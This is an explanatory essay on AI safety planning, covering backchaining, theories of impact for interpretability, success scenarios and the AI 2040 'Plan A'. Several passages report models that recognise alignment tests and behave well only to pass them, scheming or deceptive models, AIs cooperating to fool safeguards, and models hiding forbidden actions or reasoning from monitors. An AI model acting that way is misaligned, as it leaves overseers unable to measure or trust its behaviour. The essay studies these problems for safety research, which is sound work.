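# Planning AI safety backward from success: theories of change, success scenarios and nearcasts

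## Reasoning backward from a safe outcome to today's research

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Much of the field concerns systems that don't exist yet, which makes it hard to tell good work from bad. An engineer who strengthens a bridge can load it and measure the result, but a researcher who wants to keep a future AI system under human control, when that system is more capable than its makers, has no such system to test. The researcher has to choose a project now, and may learn whether it helped only when it is too late to try anything else.

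One way to choose what to work on is *backchaining*, which means starting from a goal, asking what must be true just before it, and repeating until you reach a task you can do today. In AI safety, the goal is a future in which advanced AI has gone well, and the task might be an experiment, a policy paper or a job application. Researchers have used backchaining to defend particular kinds of technical research and to write success scenarios. The AI strategist Holden Karnofsky has used it in "nearcasts", in which he plans for powerful AI that arrives soon, in a world much like today's.

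*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky, in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, defines it by its "world-changing consequences" and does not specify the system's design. Other writers use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence for AI that far exceeds them. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and alignment research is meant to prevent it. *Interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer those workings. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists alignment research and interpretability among the field's main interventions, along with AI control, which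 constrains a system's harmful behaviour.

A *theory of change* explains how a piece of work leads, step by step, to a wanted outcome. AI safety writers also call this a "theory of impact". The term "theory of change" comes from the evaluation of social programmes. According to *TOC Origins*, Carol Weiss popularised it in 1995 as a name for the assumptions that connect a programme's small steps to its long-term goal. Energy planners use backcasting, a method closely related to backchaining. The name comes from John Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982), and *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) traces the method to studies made after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

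### From the goal to a task

Backchaining starts with a description of the desired outcome that is specific enough for an observer to tell whether it has happened. The planner names the conditions that must hold just before that outcome, then works out what must hold before each of those, and continues until reaching something a person can do now. The planner then goes back along the chain and writes down the assumption behind each link.

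Raemon, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, has published the "win condition" from which he plans his own work. In this scenario, the world halfheartedly slows AI development, gaining at least a few years, and researchers find a way to do a great deal of alignment research very fast. Communication and coordination are also good enough for people in power to make difficult, high-stakes decisions about how to deploy increasingly capable AI. Raemon is working on a long-running project on methods for faster alignment research, including the use of language models as research tools. His main focus now is what he calls "waking up humanity", or persuading people directly that the risk is real, which should help build the support a slowdown needs.

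The beliefs behind the chain are more open to dispute. Raemon thinks that aligning a vastly superhuman system takes skill in technical philosophy, so he wants people with that skill to lead the fast research. He also thinks that giving the research to large numbers of moderately superhuman AIs would, by default, give them control of the future. One commenter disagreed, arguing that good control work should leave developers with trustworthy AIs by the time they hand anything over. Another argued that once alignment works, it matters enormously who controls the AI, so good institutions should come before the technical solution. Raemon also considers other scenarios, including one with no pause and one in which a pause lasts for decades and international coordination must last as long.

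Writing a plan down can show which assumptions it depends on. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a LessWrong essay, does this for someone thinking of joining an AI company to test its models for biological risk. The plan starts from the premise that avoiding unsafe superintelligence requires somebody, at some point, to decide against training or releasing a dangerous system. It places the work inside the company because a company is likelier to listen to its own testers than to outsiders. It also assumes that biological risk is worrying enough to change the decision, and that the particular test bears on that risk. The largest assumption is that the company would really slow down or add safeguards because of what its testers found. Anyone who doubts this has much less reason to take the job, however good the test. If the assumption seems sound, the tester can leave the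 earlier ones alone for a while and recheck only the two about biological risk for each new test.

A story this detailed will almost certainly not come true as written, and the essay does not offer it as a forecast. Being unable to think of even one such story is the warning sign. A researcher can easily cheat by picking a project first and then composing a chain of reasoning from the goal down to it. The finished chain looks the same on paper, but when a colleague points out a broken link, someone who was really reasoning from the goal changes the plan.

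Someone can reason backward honestly, with every step sound, and still choose the wrong action. In another of the essay's examples, avoiding superintelligence needs international coordination, coordination needs politicians, politicians listen to the public, and one's friends are members of the public, so one should talk to friends about extinction risk. That would probably help, but approaching a local representative or finding a larger audience might help much more, and nothing in the chain of reasoning shows this.

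### What the odds of a chain imply

A plan with many steps can be likely to fail even if each step is likely to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has five steps and that each has a 70% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked. The plan succeeds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If three such plans are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.168)³, or about 42%.

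Plans in AI safety often share some links. Several may need AI companies to act on researchers' findings, for instance, or need a few more years before transformative AI arrives. If all three plans share their first two links, both must hold (a 49% chance) for any plan to work, and the chance of at least one success becomes 0.49 × (1 − (1 − 0.343)³), about 35%.

| Illustrative case, each link 70% likely | Chance that at least one plan succeeds |
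|---|---|
| One plan of five links | 17% |
| Three independent plans | 42% |
| Three plans sharing their first two links | 35% |
| Ten independent plans | 84% |
| Ten plans sharing their first two links | 48% |

On these numbers, a field that relies on one plan will probably fail, and even a field with ten plans may be much less diversified than it looks. If the plans all share the same two links, adding more of them can never raise the total chance of success above 49%. Improving a shared link helps more than improving a link that only one plan uses. With three plans, raising a shared link from 70% to 80% adds about five percentage points to the total, while the same improvement to an unshared link adds about one.

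A plan's chance of success is also different from how much one project adds to that chance. In the single plan with a 17% chance, a project that raises one link from 70% to 72% raises the plan's chance from 16.8% to 17.3%, or by half a percentage point. The project contributes less if another team would have done the work anyway, and less again if a different plan would have succeeded without the project.

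Evaluators of social programmes know this gap well. Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* breaks a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people into fifteen small steps, from the training being available nearby to the trainees staying in their jobs. Weiss reports that in the best cases, such schemes produce an employment rate perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than non-participants. In one much-praised San Diego programme, the rate was about 6 percent higher than in a control group after two years, and some of that difference had faded by the fifth. Many of the trainees who found work would have found it without the course. Evaluators could use a control group to estimate the programme's effect, but AI safety researchers have no equivalent way to see what would have happened without their project.

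### Working forward from what is possible now

*Forward-chaining* starts from what a researcher can study or build now and follows up on informative results. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez describes working both this way and in the opposite direction. Sometimes he starts with a problem and looks for an approach, which he calls top-down. At other times he notices that a technique seems to work, or gets a curious answer from a model, and pursues it before he has fully worked out which problem it serves. In one project, he was paying contractors to write questions that would reveal whether models expressed bad inclinations, such as a wish for power. Each round took about a week. Frustrated, he spent a weekend getting a language model to write the questions instead, and had a working batch by the end of it. Reasoning backward from a safe future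 seems unlikely to have led him to that shortcut.

Perez thinks this style works best just after a new model or capability appears, when nobody has yet tried the easy experiments. It also depends on speed, so he treats it as a red flag if one round of experiments takes more than a day or the first one needs a month of preparation. He prefers the opposite approach when earlier researchers have already done the easy work, or when some problems have to come before others. His example is robustness to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, which he expected to do serious harm soon. Some questions have no quick experiment. Before a study of models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour, a colleague spent a week just thinking about which failure was worth demonstrating.

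One reader of the interview objected that choosing projects that are quick and that other people already talk about reliably yields publications but almost no counterfactual impact, because someone else would have done something similar. Perez answered that his approach is wrong for anyone who finds the existing research agendas unpromising or thinks they already get more work than they deserve. He believes that some decent agendas lack people to carry them out, and that a fast team can double the amount of good work on one of them. They disagree about whether alignment research is short of ideas or execution, and the answer could easily differ from one area to the next. Perez shares some of the critic's concern, and advises researchers to keep a specific alternative project in mind because it is easy to feel, in the middle of a project, that carrying on is useful.

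How much work backward reasoning takes also depends on the problem. In the psychological model behind *Why people predict backward or forward*, reasoning backward takes fewer steps when future events outnumber past ones, and reasoning forward takes fewer in the opposite case. Backward reasoning therefore takes little work when only a few situations could have led to the goal. It suits chess poorly because so many positions lead to checkmate that players spend the opening accumulating a general advantage and plan a particular mate only near the end. The Imperial Japanese Navy planned for war with the United States by reasoning back from one decisive fleet battle, which shaped even the types of ship it built, and it left Japan's merchant shipping poorly defended. American industry might have beaten any plan Japan made, so the case proves little by itself, but it illustrates overcommitment to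 one imagined ending.

### Breaking the story of failure

Mark Xu's *Defusing AGI Danger* raises the same worry about fixing on a single path, using the example of a bomb about to explode near some people. Someone backchaining might decide to defuse the bomb, realize that this requires knowing about bombs, and plan to take a class, but there is no time for one. Xu instead asks why the explosion would hurt anyone. The timer reaches zero, current flows to the explosive, fragments fly outward, people are standing close by, and nothing is in the way. If that story is complete, breaking any step makes everyone safe, so moving the people back would work as well as cutting a wire.

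Xu tried this on an argument for danger by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has also criticised backchaining. Two steps in the argument, that someone will build AGI and that companies will deploy it widely, looked hard to prevent because of economic incentives. So Xu concentrated on the claims that AGIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals and that those goals will differ from what people want. He asked why each claim would be true and arrived at six research questions, including how to prevent a system's goals from becoming large in scope as it generalises, and whether some simple goal, such as winning a debate, might produce an aligned agent.

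All this depends on the story being the true one. A programmer who finds no bug in the first ten lines of a thousand-line program has learned only a little, and Xu grants that anyone who expects disaster by default is in that position. He recommends that such people backchain to the outcome they want. Breaking stories of failure suits people who expect AI to go fairly well unless something specific goes wrong.

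Most researchers are unsure which of these is right, and in the comments Xu and a reader debated how to divide effort between them. Xu's first instinct was to put everything into the more likely option, just as the best guess for every digit in a random sequence of 80% ones is "1". The reader replied that research has diminishing returns. If the value of work on each approach grows with the logarithm of the hours spent, the best share *x* for the more likely one maximises 0.8 log *x* + 0.2 log(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.8, a split in proportion to one's confidence. The logarithm is a guess, though, and it fits a whole field better than one person. Perez thinks that a new researcher who spends twenty hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, because keeping up with the project takes all that time, and that beyond this point output rises faster than hours. If he is right, individual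 researchers should mostly stick to one project at a time, and the field has to diversify by having different people work on different approaches.

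## Neel Nanda's list and the demand for a theory of impact

In 2022 Neel Nanda, then working on interpretability at Anthropic, kept hearing different arguments for how mechanistic interpretability would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). He spent one to three hours writing them down and published 19 of them as *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022).

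Some of the entries overlap, and Nanda thought he could have made the list much shorter. The entries describe roughly five ways to lower risk. Nanda ran a small discussion group whose members scored each argument out of ten, and the table shows how the group ranked them.

| Route | Arguments, with their place in the group's order |
|---|---|
| Better research | Seeing why a model gives misaligned answers, which speeds up other alignment work (1st); predicting how future systems will behave (7th); forecasting sudden jumps in capability or alignment (11th); a machine learning field that understands its models and their failures better (14th); the plain thought that understanding must help somehow (15th); learning how a model does a task, then doing it without deploying the model (17th) |
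| Auditing | Checking a trained model for deception (2nd); checking it for misalignment of any kind (3rd); giving aligned AIs the tools to inspect more powerful ones (9th) |
| Evidence that persuades others | Finding real examples of failures known only in theory (4th); making the field's ignorance of its own models more obvious (16th) |
| Changes to training | Checking alignment at each step when AI systems help to train stronger ones (5th); catching misalignment early in a training run (6th); rewarding right reasons as well as right actions (8th); using the length of an explanation to draw out what a model really knows (10th); making an interpretability tool part of the training objective (13th) |
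| Norms and regulation | An expectation that companies inspect a model before deploying it (12th); rules that regulators can enforce with auditing tools (18th); trust between developers who can inspect each other's systems (19th) |

Nanda called the highest-scoring argument a "force-multiplier on alignment research". A researcher who can see what went wrong inside a model learns more from each experiment than one who sees only the model's answer. He warned readers not to take the scores seriously, since the participants gave them off the cuff and might not stand by them later. They aren't evidence about which arguments are right, though it is interesting that a group keen on interpretability put "enabling coordination/cooperation" last.

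Most of the entries also depend on the same first step, in which interpretability tools reveal something true and important about an advanced model, so together they offer much less protection than 19 independent plans would.

### The dispute over auditing

The group disagreed most about one of its favourites, auditing a fully trained model. A developer would look inside the model for misalignment and release it only if confident that it was safe. Nanda was much more excited about this than the other participants, who preferred to use the tools during training to prevent a deceptive model from arising.

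Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, took the other participants' side in a reply to Nanda. If an audit shows the model is fine, he argued, the model would have been fine without the audit. If it shows the model is deadly, the developer holds it back, and some other developer with worse tools or less care releases a similar one. The audit can still help by giving people more time, but Shah thought this works only if people were unsure about the danger, the tools produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time changes the outcome. By contrast, a tool used in training only has to remove deception that would otherwise have appeared.

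Shah added that the probability of the conditions matters as well as their number, since three likely conditions can be more likely to all hold than one unlikely condition.

Nanda doubted that the one condition for a training tool would hold. Training changes a model in whatever way improves its score. If the score depends on what the tool reports, training may produce a model that the tool misreads, which would also leave the developer without a reliable tool. A model that never gets such feedback has no way to learn how its thoughts look from outside. Nanda compared such a model to himself with sophisticated aliens reading his mind, since he would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought that they could not spot. One commenter thought this comparison was backward, because people inspecting a very capable AI would be more like five-year-olds reading an adult's mind.

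Participants who favoured training replied that a model could avoid deceptive thoughts at the moment of acting by following habits it had formed earlier. They also thought that training could stop deception early, because a model presumably has to be a clumsy deceiver, which the tool would catch, before it becomes a sophisticated one that might fool the tool.

Shah suggested using some tools in training and others in a final audit. He also agreed with a commenter that audits could help if every major developer had the tools, or if one developer had enough of a lead to try again after a failure. In March 2023 he amended his argument, writing that it undersold auditing, because rivals who know that a company audits its models deeply may worry less about what it will release and feel less pressure to race. He had no strong opinion on the size of this effect, but it gives an audit some value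 even when the model is fine, which his original argument had ruled out.

### Segerie's attack and Ngo's defence

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another AI safety researcher, published a long attack on nearly all of the list. He had once spoken about the dangers of AI and then about interpretability, and a listener asked what the point of the second part was. Segerie thought the field had no good answer, because it could not describe what success would look like.

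One candidate was to list every concept a model represents and check the list for dangerous ones, which Segerie considered doomed from the start. Another was complete reverse-engineering, which he noted had been hard even for very small models. In one study of a two-layer model, researchers revised their hypothesis four times and could then account for 86% of the model's performance. A well-known analysis of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, explained why the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word in a sentence, but not why those two names were among the likely options.

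Segerie also thought that audits for deception were out of reach, and that developers could catch a scheming model more easily by reading its plans. He expected that the first AI systems capable of a takeover would probably have to write out their plans in English. He put the chance of this at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had set out the hypothesis, put it at 20%. Finally, Segerie argued that too many newcomers were going into interpretability when AI governance needed them more, because enough coordination between developers and governments would prevent a catastrophe, which interpretability could not do by itself.

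Richard Ngo, the researcher whose argument for AI danger Xu took apart, strongly disagreed, saying this was the wrong way to reason about new science. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought alignment researchers spend too much effort backchaining from the end states they want and too little forward-chaining toward questions that give useful feedback. He added that most machine learning researchers make the opposite mistake. Shah defended the work in a similar way, as a bet on creating new abilities that later alignment techniques could use.

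Segerie objected that anyone could use this defence to avoid explaining their research programme. People still have to decide which agendas to join, and he saw no way to do that without comparing their prospects and difficulties. Ngo replied that "I don't see how" is a weak objection to research, because nobody sees how until someone invents the technique.

Both points can be right, because they apply to different decisions. Ngo's examples are a good reason not to demand a worked-out application from each scientist, but they give little help to a funder who has to choose among fifty applicants. On that question Ngo partly agreed with Segerie. Based on Segerie's figures, he thought people were probably overweighting interpretability.

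Segerie later said that some of the claims in his attack were now incorrect and that interpretability looked more feasible than he had thought, mainly because of progress with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into readable parts. He still stood by what he had said about the community's priorities.

Nanda also looked back on his list and largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He goes back and forth on whether researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day or just do good science and take easy opportunities. Either way, he thinks it is better to have several routes to impact in mind than to backchain carefully from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

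### North Stars and proxy tasks

By 2025 Nanda was at Google DeepMind and had become much less hopeful about full reverse-engineering. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. That December, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues proposed a new way to choose projects in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They argue that researchers should begin with a theory of change and pick a problem on its path, which they call the *North Star*. Because this problem usually concerns future models, researchers can't test it directly, so they also need a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models.

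Suppose the theory of change is that developers need to measure how well aligned future models are. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would make this measurement unreliable, so the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. A proxy task is good only if success at it would make you believe you were closer to the North Star. The team warns that even a good proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every strategic lie.

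The framework also allows curiosity-driven research. A researcher can start in what the team calls a *robustly useful setting*, one that resembles important aspects of future systems and looks promising for several reasons. Examples include models that reason at length before answering, and real cases of deception by deployed models. Toy models and GPT-2 Small do not count, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier systems. The researcher explores freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then has to find a proxy task that shows the insight is real. If there isn't one, the team advises moving on or extending the deadline at most once.

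Two researchers whom the team supervised worked roughly this way. They compared a reasoning model with the simpler model it came from and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. They guessed that the simpler model could already backtrack but couldn't pick the right moments to do it. To test this, they had the simpler model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They found this proxy task after the insight, which the framework allows.

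### What the team learned from two cases

Sparse autoencoders are the team's main example of work that went wrong. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would stand for something a person can recognise. They usually judged these tools by how few items they used and how accurately they rebuilt the original activity. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that scored better. But nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what a tool with less error could do that the old one couldn't. Nanda and colleagues feel they learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would work.

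They learned much more when they tested the tool on specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model had similarly poor results. The tool was good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as signs inside a model of whether it has learned any facts about a given person. The team kept using it for that purpose but cut back its research on the method. So the technique that had done most to change Segerie's mind lost much of its support at Google DeepMind within about a year.

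The team's favourite success came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A small group led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

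Removing the direction might have caused some of the bad behaviour behind the 8% instead of revealing it, because the direction might have carried other concepts too. Nanda's team considered this and does not think it happened here. Even on a cautious reading, the experiment showed that the 0% could not be trusted, which is valuable to know before a release. It also gave some support to Nanda's old hopes for auditing, although Shah's doubts were about what a company does with such a finding.

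The project is also an odd example of reasoning backward, because although it fits the framework well in hindsight, it began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of letting them guide the research. Nanda and colleagues accept that this works for Lindsey's group, which has excellent judgement and early access to new models that few people have examined. They don't expect most researchers to have either advantage.

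### The objection returns

Ngo repeated his objection in stronger terms when the framework came out. He argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years, the horizon Nanda's team had set. Ngo counts mechanistic interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. But he fears that a project like suppressing test awareness could shift from fixing models to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

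Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental, engineering-style work, so anyone who thinks such work can succeed should lean toward it. He accepted that it might do harm but expected it to reduce risk substantially overall. Ngo thinks that work without deep principles behind it helps only if people get lucky. So the two disagree about how hard the problem is as well as how to plan, and a better theory of change would not settle that. Nanda's team concedes that undirected science may produce the largest discoveries, and wants some of the field to pursue it. It argues only that researchers already find such work so appealing that the next person to join should probably do something more practical.

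A later critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, holds that once a field measures both understanding and performance on tasks, work on tasks displaces work on understanding. Its example is a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One model translates a snapshot of internal activity into prose, a second turns the prose back into activity, and training rewards the pair for matching the original. The critic objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced the explanation, and that the first model may make things up. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. That answers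 part of the worry about invention, but a developer who has to run a second method each time still cannot rely on this one alone.

Researchers also dispute whether the ambitious route has stalled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers turned to tools like sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata blames much of the mixing on ordinary flaws in the design of an early image model. With those flaws corrected, he finds that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, up from almost none. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for the largest language models, as he expects, Nanda's team may have given up on reverse-engineering because of the limits of one family of tools.

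### Theories of change become routine

By the end of 2023, other writers had published theories of change for AI auditing and for the scientific study of deep learning. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, now gives one for each research agenda. For pragmatic interpretability, which has an estimated 30 to 60 full-time equivalent researchers, the theory is that people with interpretability skills can quickly build tools for monitoring and controlling models, with measurable effects on problems such as hidden goals. Entries like this make agendas easier to compare, as Segerie wanted, but they are much too short to expose weak assumptions, such as the assumption that a company will act on problems its monitoring tools detect.

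Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as Nanda's. For years its main goal was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that the written reasoning Segerie wanted to rely on is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

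The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise. But Lindsey argues that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

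## Scenarios of a successful transition to advanced AI

Researchers who want the same monitoring tools may have different successful outcomes in mind. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, noticed that researchers who said their goal was to build safe AI often meant different things. He asked them to name their "success stories", the scenarios in which their line of research contributes to a good outcome, and compared five he had heard. The table gives his ratings on four of his seven dimensions.

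| Story | Difficulty of the safety work | Lead over rivals needed | Needs strong global coordination | Reliance on human safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton: a superintelligent AI takes over the world and runs it by human values | Very high | High | No | Low |
| Pivotal Tool: people use an AI for one limited, decisive act, and it then waits for instructions | Medium | High | No | High |
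| Corrigible Contender: AIs that follow their users' short-term wishes hold their own against other AIs | High | None | No | High |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver: world powers limit AI, and modest, safe systems improve lives while research continues | Low | None | Yes | Medium |
| Research Assistant: the leading project uses AI helpers to extend its lead and prepare one of the other endings | Low | Low | No | Medium |

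Each story has at least one demanding requirement. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver needs only easy safety work and no lead over rivals, but it requires close cooperation among world powers. The Corrigible Contender needs no cooperation, but it has to keep up with rivals who ignore safety, so Dai rated it as the only story that cannot tolerate any loss of capability. A safety technique that makes an AI much slower could therefore be valuable in a plan for a Pivotal Tool but nearly useless in a plan for a Contender.

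Readers disputed some of the ratings. One thought the Pivotal Tool relied little on human safety, since he imagined competent, careful people using it to shut down dangerous projects. Dai answered that this was a reason to expect those people to behave well, but that the story would still depend on their doing so. Rohin Shah, whom Dai credited with the Interim story, thought the world might or might not turn out to need strong coordination. Another reader thought most technical work was still so basic that it could serve most of the stories. Dai partly agreed, but said that work on safe question-answering systems seemed to make sense mainly for the Pivotal Tool.

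### Six sketches from 2022

Marius Hobbhahn and four co-authors wrote a fuller set of stories in 2022. They quoted Holden Karnofsky, who saw "a big vacuum" where there should have been well-thought-through visions of a realistic best case. Karnofsky thought AI companies might quickly endorse such a vision, and that this could be worth billions of philanthropic dollars. He later wrote success stories of his own.

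Two of the six scenarios depend on luck. In the first, alignment turns out to be easy, perhaps because some simple mechanism is mostly enough to achieve it, as elections keep governments roughly in line with voters. Hobbhahn and his co-authors would like this to be true but think it unlikely, and they note that societies survive market failures, whereas one misaligned AI could be disastrous. In the second, research achieves no breakthrough, but the first transformative AI happens to do what its operators intend, and they use it to align its successors. This scenario also requires a way to stop everyone else from deploying an unaligned system.

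In a third scenario, many imperfect safeguards work together. Several companies build powerful systems, governments make safety a priority, and when a model fools some of the tests, another test catches it. The group found this more plausible than easy alignment, but it fails if AIs improve faster than the safeguards or cooperate to deceive them. The group thought an accident followed by regulation was even more likely, though also somewhat unlikely. In that scenario, a finance firm's AI crashes the stock market, the recession destroys hundreds of millions of jobs, and governments respond with strict rules that give alignment research time to catch up. The group modelled it on the history of nuclear power.

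The last two scenarios depend on governments. The US and China might agree to prevent hasty or secret development, which works only if both accept burdensome checks against cheating. Or one government might run an "Apollo Project" with such a large lead that it can spend heavily on safety and persuade others to stop. Hobbhahn and his co-authors doubted that any country could get that far ahead, or that it would necessarily use the lead well.

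They then listed "catalysts", factors that could make success likelier, and matched them to the scenarios.

| Scenario | Catalysts |
|---|---|
| Easy alignment | Fast technical progress |
| Many safeguards | Benchmarks, fire alarms (thresholds that trigger a warning), auditing firms, red teams, contingency plans, norms, bounties, security clearances, whistleblower protection, transparency rules |
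| Accident and regulation | Lobbying, publicity, field-building, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks |
| Alignment by chance | International treaties, domestic laws, steering development toward AI that is easier to align |
| US–China cooperation | International treaties, monitoring of computing power, diplomacy |
| Apollo Project | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

A planner who wants work that would be useful in several futures can look for catalysts that appear in more than one scenario. Red teams, the people a developer pays to find failures, appear in three. Auditing firms, benchmarks, treaties, domestic laws, diplomacy and security clearances appear in two each, and the other twelve catalysts appear in one each.

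The count is a poor guide to what matters most, because it leaves out how likely each scenario is and how much the catalyst would add. Suppose each of the three scenarios with red teams has a 5% chance of getting under way, and red teams raise the chance of success in each by four percentage points. They then add 3 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.6 percentage points, to the overall chance of a good outcome. If US–China cooperation has a 10% chance of getting under way, and monitoring computing power raises its chance of success by 30 points, monitoring adds 3 points, five times as much from a single entry. These numbers are invented, but a large effect from monitoring is plausible because an agreement that nobody can check is worth little. The count also depends on how thoroughly the group filled in each row. The scenario with many safeguards accounts for ten of the 27 entries, yet its row omits domestic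 laws, even though governments play a large part in it.

### How complete the stories are

Hobbhahn and his co-authors also named ten variables that affect several scenarios at once. They include when transformative AI arrives, how quickly superintelligence follows, how many actors are involved and how willing they are to cooperate. Another is the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Companies may pay a small tax voluntarily, but somebody probably has to make them pay a large one.

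Even if each of the ten variables had only three possible values, there would be 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations, so six stories cover very little of what could happen. In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Katzke (2024) puts the limit for reasoning through combinations by hand at about four to six variables. Considering the variables one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because they interact. For instance, more time before AGI usually seems better, but an earlier arrival might be preferable if alignment is easy.

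Readers also found gaps within the stories. One asked what happens in the easy-alignment scenario if bad actors build the first aligned AI, or if well-meaning people build it but don't know what to do next. Hobbhahn's group agreed that this was fair criticism and said they had left such problems out to keep the piece short. Another reader doubted that an accident would lead to sensible regulation. This reader thought other countries might just get angry at the country responsible and fix the particular flaw, and that new rules might restrict how people use AI in one industry while companies kept building larger models.

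A third reader asked whether the success would last. A co-author answered that the most realistic outcome was a mixture of approaches that "never feels fully stable", like the situation with nuclear weapons today but worse. Real stability would probably require either very tough controls that let only one actor reach AGI, or enough trust for rivals to build it together.

These objections match the tests Katzke proposes for a *theory of victory*, an account of how humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Katzke thinks such theories may be more useful than descriptions of threats, because it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many. A theory of victory should be plausible, guide action, and describe a success that can be sustained. By these tests, easy alignment is something to hope for, but a weak plan. It also deals only with AIs that pursue their own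 goals, and doesn't address what people might do with obedient ones.

### Plan A

The most detailed success scenario so far is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group was known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends a plan, called Plan A, in which the US and China jointly regulate frontier AI and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, told Lawfare that many ambitious plans fall apart when someone works out in detail how to carry them out. He calls this test "scenario scrutiny". The story assumes that the American government chooses well, while other countries behave as the team actually expects they would.

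Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the end state in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten). AIs that people have very good reason to trust take final control over the most dangerous levers, such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the story, though Alexander says the AIs should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

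The rest of the plan is easiest to explain backward. To trust AIs that far, people need a reliable way to align them, and the team expects to get it from a huge workforce of AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Using that workforce safely means keeping AI at that level of capability for years. Neither country will hold back unless it can check that the other is doing the same, so both need to know where nearly all the world's AI chips are.

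The story therefore starts with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new chips. They also trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides inspect. Companies publish how they train their models but keep the weights secret. To make progress reversible, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would have to destroy its data centres or let its rival seize them. Under a shared ceiling, AI improves until the mid-2030s and then pauses at expert level.

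Life during this slowdown would change faster than at any time in history. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, annual economic growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while the rest live well on a "citizens' dividend".

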